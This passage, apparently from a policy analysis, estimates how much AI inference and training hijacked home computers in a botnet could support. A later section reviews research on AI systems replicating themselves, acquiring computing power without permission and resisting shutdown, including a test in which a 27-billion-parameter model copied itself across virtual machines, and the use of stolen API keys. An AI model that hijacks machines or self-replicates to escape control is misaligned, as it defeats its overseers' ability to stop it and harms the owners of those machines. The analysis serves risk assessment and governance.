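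Hijacked machines look much worse for joint training. The middle case has 23 machines, while Pluralis-8B had about 60 contributors at once, plus 44 machines supplied by Pluralis. If each of the 23 ran at 33 trillion FLOP/s, the earlier estimate for RTX 4090s, they would perform about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, about a fifth of Pluralis-8B's measured total of 3.08 × 10²².

In the high case, the total would be about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than Covenant-72B used. But the software would have to coordinate 2,200 unreliable machines, and nobody has shown that it can. The resulting model might also be disappointing, since Covenant-72B performed only about as well as older data-centre models, and anyone can download stronger ones for free. Training an existing model further makes more sense, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes this phase as particularly suitable for scattered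 machines.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time from its low to its high value and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Assumption changed | Machines running inference | Machines training |
|---|---|---|
| Usable graphics card | 1,140 to 45,600 | 2 to 90 |
| Memory | 5,700 to 21,400 | 5 to 104 |
| Connection | 9,600 to 12,000 | 8 to 60 |
| Hours available | 3,800 to 22,800 | 8 to 45 |

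For inference, the estimate depends most on the share of devices with a usable graphics card, which changes it 40-fold, compared with sixfold for availability. Knowing whether a botnet consists of gaming PCs or routers would therefore improve the estimate more than knowing exactly how many devices it has.

For training, the memory requirement removes the most machines. In the middle case, it removes 99.5% of the machines with a usable card. If software could train on 12-gigabyte cards with ordinary amounts of RAM, and a fifth of the cards qualified, the number of machines training at any moment would rise from 23 to 900. These cards would mostly be slower, and the model would have to be smaller or use more stages.

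Multiplying the percentages also assumes they are unrelated, which is unlikely, since people with expensive graphics cards may also pay for faster internet. If every machine with enough memory also had enough upload speed, the middle case would have 150 machines training at once. But someone who bought an expensive card for games would probably notice quickly if another program were using it.

### Could an AI system rely on scattered machines?

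Researchers have also considered whether an AI system could obtain computing power without permission and keep itself running. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics chips to train but only a few to run. He cites 2024 work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, on future systems that might acquire computing power, copy themselves to new servers and resist shutdown. He thinks a very dangerous system with these abilities could be extraordinarily difficult to stop.

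Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that governments should preserve their ability to restrict AI development. His point about running a model with a few chips applies to a single cluster, not to home computers. He puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte. Holding them would take thirteen H100s, or 125 home cards with 8 gigabytes each. If each trip between homes took 50 milliseconds, one token would take more than 6 seconds, and a 500-token answer would take about 52 minutes.

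Small models make a stronger case for home machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents. The model can run on one A100, a data-centre card that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. The paper argues that consumer hardware could produce the same result, because the model is below the 40-billion-parameter limit that Epoch AI set for cards like the RTX 5090.

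That is true only of the better home cards. At 4 bits, the model's weights take 13.5 gigabytes, so the model needs at least a 16-gigabyte card, which about a fifth of the Steam users had. Rounding the weights could also make the model less capable, so a success on data-centre hardware does not show how well the rounded version would do.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It says the largest models need too much computing power for malware that operates independently of an AI provider, but a model that fits on one graphics card does not. Both papers therefore support the idea that scattered machines could be enough for some purposes, but neither suggests that home computers could run the strongest models well.

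*Distributed and Decentralised Training* places more emphasis on data centres. It argues that publishing a model's weights does not spread its abilities on a large scale, because running the model at that scale still takes specialised clusters that most people cannot afford. Governments can intervene at those clusters. Barnett also notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power.

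The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also emphasises access to data centres. It says that an AI system that can use cloud computers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. It reports that models could not reliably complete some necessary steps, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers, and describes a large gap between laboratory demonstrations and an AI system that could keep running despite efforts to stop it.

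Some of this evidence is old. The report's chart of replication tests covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were well behind the leading models by 2026, though both already did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says success in the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It found no evidence that models had tried to replicate spontaneously. The four-machine test with Qwen3.6-27B is more recent, but people set up that experiment too.

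If identity checks keep an AI system from renting cloud computers, hijacked home machines become more useful to it, however inefficient they are. But it might also use stolen access to data centres. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its API keys, a code that lets a program use AI models on a provider's computers. An intruder with such a key doesn't need a graphics card, but loses access when someone cancels the key.

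A scattered population of small models might be hard to remove even if the models weren't very powerful. Barnett says some AI systems that can replicate might spread widely while being far from able to cause large-scale harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Cleaning up a million home computers could be extremely costly even if none of them could run a leading model.

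Better algorithms could make the same machines more useful. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. In 100 days, the middle-case training pool would do about 1/75 of the computing used to train Covenant-72B. At the estimated rates, better algorithms could make up the difference in one to four years, if the machines also had enough memory and fast enough connections. Data centres could use the same improvements, so the pool would not necessarily get closer to the leading models even if it reached Covenant-72B's level.
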